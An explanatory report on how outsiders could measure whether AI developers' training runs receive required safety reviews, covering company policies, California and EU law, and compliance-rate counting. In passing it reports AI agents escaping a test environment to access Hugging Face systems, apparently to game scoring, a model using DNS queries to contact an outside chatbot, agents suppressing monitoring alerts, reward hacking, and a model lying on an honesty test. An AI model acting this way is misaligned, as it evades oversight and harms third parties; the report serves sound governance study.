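# Verifying compliance with safety review requirements for AI training runs

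## Which training runs need a safety review, and who requires it

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models say that they review the safety of their most powerful training runs, and some laws now hold them to what they say. Verifying compliance means establishing, from outside the company, how many training runs needed a review and what share of those had a valid one in time, which is the compliance rate. The company holds the information needed for both figures. Counting the runs also requires knowing which ones need a review, when it must happen and who requires it, and these rules differ considerably between companies and between laws.

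### What a training run is

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output a model produces for a given input. A training run is a single process of adjusting those parameters on computing hardware, whether continuous or paused and resumed. Software feeds data to the model, measures how far its output is from the target, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this for days or months. At intervals it saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Engineers can use a checkpoint to resume the run after a hardware failure, return to an earlier state, start a second run, or test a partly trained model.

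The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. One operation is one FLOP (short for floating-point operation). For a model that learns from text, a common approximation is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10²⁶ FLOP. The same total can come from the hardware side, as the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the running time. Suppose 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieve 40% of that in practice. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in a little under five months. These figures are illustrative and describe no actual run, but the two totals matter, because lawmakers have chosen them as thresholds.

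Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after this first, text-based stage. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, often with tools for running code. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the attempt. The software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the computation is used to produce the attempts, and the formula above omits that computation, so an RL run's FLOP total depends partly on what is counted.

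RL also carries a distinct risk called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. If the grader rewards the shortcut, training reinforces it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes preventing reward hacking as the first line of defence in OpenAI's plans. The model also acts on real computers during training, so it can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release it. Developers therefore confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems.

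Outsiders see almost nothing of a training run. The hardware is in private data centres, and the logs and checkpoints stay on the company's systems. The public gets only a finished model, which may be the product of one run or of dozens, some of them abandoned. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold, and the public learned of that run because OpenAI chose to announce it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

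### The Hugging Face incident

The incident behind that announcement happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) at OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the agents were trying to get the answers when they exploited a previously unknown bug to leave the test environment, and they then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR, which later investigated, thought the attack had more to do with finding out how the test was scored than with getting the answers. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running any workload that could execute code or use tools with internet access, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training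 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. California has since sued the company, and its attorney general counts the incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The agents in the July incident were taking a test, so a rule that covered only training runs would not have applied to them. In September, during training, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through DNS queries, the look-ups that translate web addresses into numerical ones. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the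 models cut off from the internet. Because it happened during training, the September incident is a better argument for reviewing training runs than the July one, which drew far more attention.

### What OpenAI requires of its own runs

OpenAI's older rules, set out in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, apply mainly to release. The framework sorts models by dangerous capability. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the level it labels High. It must also have them during development if the model reaches the higher level, Critical, whether or not it plans a release. This second requirement doesn't cover training runs for models below Critical. The distinction became relevant in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It confirmed the designation on 1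 September. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August.

The requirement closest to a review of each run is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. In it, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

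*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The safety case covers how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. Once it is complete, a different team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this responsibility is to count in performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

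A run's safety review can become invalid after approval, even if the run itself has not changed. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, they are to start a plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit.

OpenAI wrote of documentation before "continuing" a run, which leaves open whether a run can start without it. 卜 describes the requirement as applying before a run starts or continues, and IT之家 likewise reports that companies submit the document before they carry out the training. The difference affects any count of compliant runs. If a team trains for a week before obtaining approval at the first checkpoint, the run seems to comply with OpenAI's wording but was in breach for that week under the stricter reading.

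The guidelines are also narrow in that they cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judges the list "miles ahead" of present practice if OpenAI fully implements it, but he does not think that doing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, since the approvers OpenAI names all belong to one level of management. His first objection limits what any compliance rate can show, because a run can be reviewed on time and have every signature even when the safety argument in the review is weak.

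OpenAI has since built part of the requirement into software. Its Control Room system, as The Insider describes it, gives every research task an identifier, including RL experiments, tests and data processing. The software that runs a model must get permission from the system before the model produces any output, and any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If the Control Room fails, all requests to the models stop until it recovers. This rule is broader than the September guidelines because it covers tests like the one in July. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and the company also says that it checks continually for models running outside the system, thereby acknowledging that someone or something could bypass it.

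OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a different arrangement of reviews. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

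The stage rule does not require a review of every training run, because training belongs to the research stage, before the first gate. If a team carried out twenty runs, discarded nineteen and brought one model to that gate, the rule would require only one review. OpenAI writes in the same post that it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the September practice appears to be in use alongside the gates. However, OpenAI does not commit in the post to a safety case for each run.

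### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At the two other leading developers, the timing of review has tended to depend on a model's capability or risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's rule from the 2025 policies. The rule applies when a model reaches an alert threshold, meaning a test result that suggests a dangerous capability may be close. The company then draws up a response plan, which a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council reviews and approves. Under this rule, even a very large run does not go to the council unless it produces such a result.

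Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite that relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Because a report on risk is not a decision about a particular training run, the 2025 review points may not have carried over.

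During training, testing is more common than safety review. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, found that developers typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. An evaluation measures what a checkpoint can do. A safety review, as used here, is a documented decision by named people on whether a run may start, continue or move to the next stage. Evaluations supply evidence for that decision, but a company can run them every week without anyone deciding whether training may continue.

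OpenAI has also proposed a common trigger for the whole industry. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive capability threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary and so a weak source. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but the proposal doesn't set an exact threshold.

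### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly left companies to choose when reviews happen. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year count as large developers, and they must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework or face a fine. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, so the company's own document largely determines what it must review and when. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

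The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's. A company that has used at least that much compute to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories commit to assess and manage risks from weapons-related capabilities, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also commit to engage independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to earlier ones or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories may have to tighten security measures as a model moves through development.

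New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting than California's SB 53, but Kodama and Chen find the two laws otherwise so similar that they do not discuss the RAISE Act separately. Illinois's SB 315 is a fourth regime that requires developers to write a framework and follow it.

| Requirement | What it covers | Trigger: training, internal use or release |
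|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Models with High or Critical capability | Release at High; training as well at Critical |
| OpenAI, guidelines of September 2026 | Frontier RL runs | Training, before the run continues |
| OpenAI, stage reviews of November 2026 | Models moving to a new stage | Internal use, then release |
| Google DeepMind, policy of 2025 | Models that reach an alert threshold | A test result, rather than any of the three |
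| California, SB 53 | Developers at 10²⁶ FLOP; framework duty above $500 million revenue | Training brings the developer into scope; internal use triggers regular summaries; the framework sets other review points |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models at 10²⁵ FLOP deployed in the EU | Training size and release together; outside evaluation for each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, from 2027 |

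How much a legal duty to follow a framework constrains training runs depends on what the company has put in the framework. For SB 53 and the EU Code, OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, rather than the Preparedness Framework or the September guidelines. Its risk assessment applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the concern is a model evading oversight. Assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, and the main suite of evaluations comes before deployment. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the closest the document comes to a decision about training.

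An RL run that went ahead without a safety case would depart from the September 2026 guidelines. It would also breach the framework, and therefore SB 53, if OpenAI has since written the new practice into the framework. Even if it hasn't, the company's public statements can have legal consequences, because SB 53 also penalises certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer that wanted to limit its legal exposure would have a reason to announce run-level reviews in blog posts and leave them out of its binding framework. There is no evidence that OpenAI has reasoned this way.

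Kodama and Chen list no duty in California or the EU for developers to publish the share of their training runs that were reviewed. They find New York's law similar to California's, which gives no reason to expect such a duty there. Their guide summarises key provisions and does not replace the legal texts, though it would be strange for it to omit a duty of this kind. Large developers in California must publish their frameworks, but by Kodama and Chen's account they can do so without disclosing how many runs they carried out. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the company is to publish its findings and the changes it has made after a serious misalignment incident. Such reports cover only runs in which someone noticed a problem, so the total number of runs remains unknown.

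## Defining the compliance rate, and what outsiders have measured so far

If a developer did publish the share of its training runs that had a safety review, the figure would mean little without the counting rules behind it. In its simplest form,

compliance rate = covered runs with a valid, timely review ÷ covered runs,

where a covered run is one that a law or the company's own policy says must have a review. The division is easy. The hard part is deciding what counts as a run, which runs belong in the denominator, and which reviews are good enough for the numerator.

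A hypothetical example shows how much the compliance rate depends on these decisions. A developer keeps a run register, a list of every covered run with its start, size, owner and review. The register for one year has 40 entries. Four runs have no review. Four have a review that the reviewers finished only after training had begun. Four more were reviewed before training began, but the team didn't follow the plan the reviewers had approved. For instance, the reviewers approved a model with no internet access, and the team then trained it with access. The other 28 have a prior review that matches what the team trained.

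| What counts as compliant | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A review of any date | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| A review before the start | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| A review before the start that matches what the team trained | 28 of 40 | 70% |

The developer could publish any of these figures without lying. The 70% is the most informative about safety, because only those 28 runs began after someone with the power to refuse had considered the run that actually took place. Even that figure is accurate only if the register is complete and the reviews were genuine.

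### Where one run ends and the next begins

A run that crashes and resumes from its last checkpoint with the same settings is still one run. Branches are harder to count. Suppose a team trains a base model on text and then starts six RL runs from the final checkpoint, each with a different grader. Reviewers approve the base run but don't review the six branches. The compliance rate is 100% if all seven count as one run, but one in seven, or 14%, if each counts separately.

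Splitting can also raise the rate. If faulty hardware crashes one of the hypothetical developer's 28 compliant runs nine times, the register might list each restart as a new run under the same approval. The developer would then have 37 compliant runs out of 49, and its rate would rise from 70% to 76%.

A workable rule is that a new run begins when the team changes something the reviewers relied on, such as the training data, the grader, the model's tools or the planned amount of computation. Under this rule, a restart after a crash continues the old run, while a branch with a new grader needs its own review. Engineers often make small changes to a long run, so the rule still requires judgement, and the developer would have to write down in advance which changes count.

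Size thresholds raise a related problem when a model is trained in several runs. A text-based run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a later RL run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they use 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the rule adds the runs together, the RL run exceeds the threshold and needs a review before it starts. By then it is too late to review the text-based run in advance.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

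A threshold based on size at least gives outsiders something to measure. When coverage depends on a model's capabilities, the developer's own tests decide which runs count, and the developer has a reason to want fewer of them to count. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He is quoted in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules.

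Some policies contain very little that an outsider can check a training run against. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found that eight of twelve companies' policies set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Some of these policies have changed since. If a company's policy has no rule about training, its compliance rate for training runs is undefined rather than perfect, because there is no rule to break.

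A run should count toward the compliance rate if its planned computation exceeds the threshold, even if the developer abandons it early, because reviewers have to act before the final size is known. If only the computation finally used mattered, then under a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold the count would leave out a run that was planned at 2 × 10²⁶, started without the required review, and stopped at 10²⁵. Developers could understate their plans, so a run should also count if it later passes the threshold.

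California may settle some of this as it implements SB 53, which gives government bodies the job of verifying companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. A framework that defined a run and specified which runs need a review would leave much less room for argument.

### Deadlines, waivers and reviews that go out of date

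A policy can require the review to finish before the first training step, before training continues past an early checkpoint, before the model moves to its next stage, or before release. The four late reviews in the example fail under the first deadline and could pass under any of the others. If the policy allows a week's grace, the rate also depends on how many days late each review was. If a developer published the delay for each run, readers could apply their own deadline. Runs still in progress at the end of the year belong in the count only if their review was already due.

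A waiver is a decision that a particular run may go ahead without the usual review. Suppose the hypothetical developer's head of research had waived the review for the four runs that lack one. The compliance rate would be 80% (32 of 40) if waivers count as reviews, 78% (28 of 36) if waived runs are left out, and 70% (28 of 40) if they count as failures. Some waivers are sensible, for example when a team repeats a run that reviewers approved a month earlier. But leaving waived runs out of the denominator makes the rate easy to manipulate. A company that waived review for all twelve of its problem runs would report 28 of 28. It is safer to keep every waived run in the denominator and publish the number of waivers next to the rate.

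A run with conditional approval should count as compliant only if the team met the condition by its deadline. For example, reviewers might let a run start provided that the team installs extra monitoring before the model gets access to tools. If the register records the run as compliant on the day reviewers sign the approval, nobody has to check whether the team installed the monitoring.

A review can also lose its basis later. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta notes that the company reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If a training run's safety case had relied on the same monitoring, its argument would have failed then, even though the signatures and dates were in order.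 It seems unfair to count such a run as non-compliant from the start. It could reasonably count as compliant until the discovery, and afterwards only if staff paused it or renewed the review within a set time.

### Counting runs or counting computation

The formula so far gives a week-long RL run the same weight as a run that occupies a data centre for months. The alternative is to weight each run by the computation it used:

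weighted rate = FLOP in compliant covered runs ÷ FLOP in all covered runs.

Suppose 39 of the hypothetical developer's runs used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and the largest used 5.2 × 10²⁶, or 40% of the year's total of 1.3 × 10²⁷. The weighted rate is 81.5% if the largest run is one of the 28 that comply, and 43.1% if it is one of the 12 that fail. The unweighted rate is 70% in both cases, so a reader who saw only that figure could not tell whether the developer had properly reviewed its largest run.

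If runs are weighted by computation, a developer can't improve its rate much by carrying out many small, carefully reviewed runs. Weighting also emphasizes larger runs, which generally produce more capable models. But computation is a poor guide to what can go wrong during training. An RL run of modest size may give a model tools and network access that a much larger text-based run never involves, and its FLOP total depends partly on what the developer chooses to include. When one run makes up 40% of the total, the weighted rate also mostly reflects a single decision. Publishing both rates, along with the status of each of the largest runs, would avoid most of these problems.

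### When the rules change in mid-year

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and a revision can change the compliance rate even if conduct stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical developer started 20 of its runs before 1 July and 20 after. In each half of the year, two runs had no review, two had a late review and two had a review that did not match. On 1 July the developer replaces its rule requiring a prior, matching review with one that accepts any review, regardless of its date or whether it matches. The rate rises from 70% (14 of 20) in the first half to 90% (18 of 20) in the second, so the company could announce an improvement of 20 percentage points without having changed its conduct.

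A stricter rule makes a company that raises its standards look worse. For example, a frontier RL run that continued without structured safety documentation in October 2026 would depart from OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, but the same run in August would not. A single compliance rate for 2026 would combine runs from before and after the change. Legal compliance depends on the rule in force when each run took place, but tracking whether conduct is improving requires applying one fixed rule to every year.

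There is already a dispute of this kind about model releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI has not published the risk assessments it committed to, including for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, in Romanian, reports that the group found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

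OpenAI rejects the allegation. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach, and it says the May document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. All three launches fall short on the Midas Project's reading, but the missing tiers are not a breach if the Preparedness Framework is the right standard. The Midas Project also says that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the disagreement is about more than format.

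Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published just before SB 53 took effect to satisfy the law, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached, and thinks it is so easy to satisfy that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. In version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic then dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A compliance rate for Anthropic would therefore have to specify which document and version it measures.

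### Scores based on public documents

No outsider appears to have published a compliance rate for any developer's training runs. Researchers have instead looked for public evidence that companies keep their safety promises in general. The most careful of these studies concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

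The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so these scores are not compliance rates. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof, and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

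The denominator problem also affected the study's results. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Many companies received full credit because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight companies that do, the average was 83.9%. If compliance for training runs were calculated the same way, a developer could count every run that needed no review as compliant.

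The lowest average was for protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The paper gives this average as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The 17% figure is more credible because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

A more basic limitation is that most of the indicators measure whether a practice exists, not how often the company follows it. A company that had outsiders attack one model to look for weaknesses could earn the same point as one that did so for every model. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship. None of the 30 indicators measures whether anyone approved a training run before it started.

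The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on expert judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts had public documents and the answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators within a subject.

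The grades combine the quality of a company's written policy with its conduct, research and public statements, so a C+ can't be converted into a share of runs. Even the risk assessment part, which looks at what companies have done rather than promised, covers their current flagship models. One of the recommendations does concern the timing of reviews, calling for OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's September guidelines.

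Other trackers have narrower aims. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the content of published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. When the index appeared, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, two projects by Zach Stein-Perlman that assess what companies do and claim about safety, had not changed since September 2025. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records changes to company policies and alleged violations of them. It is a useful list of cases, but it can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because it doesn't also record every occasion on which a company followed its rules.

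### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-documented of these cases began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time and wrote in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but took the precaution because it could not rule it out.

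The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this classification, meaning protection against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the launch. If so, the omission would also have breached state law, because SB 53 had come into force in January.

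OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). In the safety report, the company had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

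Critics disputed that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents seemed clear to him. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

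OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is the weakest part of its defence. It could not establish whether the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it considered the lack of a positive result in proxy tests enough reason to leave the safeguards out. The two tests may differ in quality, and a company may be entitled to treat them differently. Still, a framework with a rule for inconclusive measurements would have prevented much of the argument.

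The case shows that two observers can agree on every fact about a launch and still record opposite compliance results. The dispute has no public resolution, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident in July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns that incident and is based on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

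### Late reports and missed steps at other companies

Google's dispute with the Midas Project was about whether a product was a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users therefore had access to it for seven days before it was announced. The inference is plausible but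 unproven. If it is correct, the public documentation was late, but the evaluations may still have been on time.

The dispute over xAI was about whether its safety rule covered a coding model. The company published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, and the framework barred deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. On that reading the launch is excluded from the compliance rate, but under the rule as Gallagher reports it, the launch is a clear failure.

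Companies occasionally report their own lapses. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it said it had fallen short of the letter of the earlier version in several instances. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about how and where to record changes to provisional tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Such reports are valuable because an outsider would have had little chance of discovering a three-day delay. But they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that looks harder for its own mistakes and publishes them will appear to have made more.

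### From released models to training runs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole companies or released models. Suppose the hypothetical developer released two models during the year, each with a complete and punctual safety report, and that the runs that produced them were among the 28 with a valid review. An outsider who scored its releases would find two out of two, but could infer only that at least two of the 40 covered runs complied, which puts the rate between 5% and 100%. Even the 5% can't be calculated without the total of 40, which the developer does not publish.

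More frequent or more detailed reports on released models would hardly narrow that range, because the runs most likely to lack a review are probably those that never led to a release. A team has less reason to document an experiment it expects to discard than a model that customers, journalists and regulators will examine.

In the November lawsuit, Bonta makes the broader complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's legal violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has made an extensive and transparent effort since the Hugging Face incident, including detailed technical and independent reports. Those reports contain more information about what went wrong in July than the indices do, but they cover only one incident and do not count the year's training runs.

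## Counting all the training runs

The hypothetical developer's 70% is the share of the 40 runs on its register that had a prior, matching review. If the developer left ten other runs off the register, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% (28 of 50) to 76% (38 of 50), depending on how many of the ten complied. With 40 missing runs, the range would be 35% to 85%. The register would look the same in every case, so an auditor could find all 40 entries accurate and learn nothing about the missing runs.

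The missing runs are also unlikely to resemble the listed ones. A team that skips a safety review has a reason to leave the run off the register, because an entry without a review would attract attention. Honest omissions are probably also more common among unreviewed runs, since a team in a hurry may forget both steps. An outsider therefore needs a register that teams can't easily avoid and independent evidence of the total number of runs.

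### How a run register would work

Clinical trials offer the best working model for counting training runs. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that when US law covers a trial, its sponsor (the organisation that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it) usually has to enter it in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. The World Health Organization has set a minimum of 24 standard data items for registers in its network.

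An entry for a training run would need at least an identifier, the person responsible, the checkpoint the run starts from, the planned amount of computation, the data centres and number of chips, and the reference number of the safety review. The starting checkpoint is needed because a size threshold may apply to several runs added together. Without the location and chip count, an outsider could not match the entry to an electricity meter or a cloud provider's bill. When the run ends, the team would add the dates, the amount of computation used, and whether it finished or abandoned the run.

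The 21 days allowed in medicine would be too long for training runs. In three weeks, 100,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or seven times the EU's threshold. The team should therefore register the run before it gets any chips. The entry should stay on the register even if the team later abandons the run.

The developer is the obvious party to keep the register, though it could then also change it. OpenAI may already have much of a register in its Control Room. OpenAI says that system makes registration a condition for running a model, which is a good design because engineers can't forget to register. In medicine, the US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, as *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* notes, so the sponsors of trials don't hold the register.

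The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a proposal to give outsiders a similar role in AI. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that the notice existed before giving the developer access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible, at first for large runs only. It remains a proposal, and it works best for rented chips, because a developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own notices.

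Companies would object that entries reveal their research plans. A regulator could keep the entries confidential and publish only the totals, but whoever calculates the compliance rate would still need to see the fields that determine whether a run is covered.

### What trial registration made measurable

Mandatory registration has allowed outsiders to calculate a compliance rate for an entire body of clinical trials. A US law of 2007 requires sponsors to post a covered trial's results within a year of its primary completion date, when the last participant has the final check for the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured how often sponsors did so. They downloaded the whole register, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019, and used software to apply the legal criteria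 to each entry. After they removed 294,817 trials that the rule did not cover, 16,650 whose results were not yet due, and 666 with official permission to delay, 4,209 trials remained.

Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time from completion to posting was 424 days, about two months over the limit. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4%.

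The calculation depended on a clear definition of which trials the 2007 law covers, and the rule that supplied one took effect only in 2017. The rule tied coverage to particular fields in the register, so a program could identify the covered trials. Two earlier studies had found much lower rates, but DeVito and colleagues point out that both had included trials the law didn't cover.

The law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor is in breach even if its trial appears overdue only because it entered the wrong date. A run register could copy this by treating a blank review date as a missing review. But it should avoid one flaw of the trial register, which, for commercial confidentiality, withholds a field that can determine whether the law covers a trial. The researchers had to leave out the trials for which that field was decisive.

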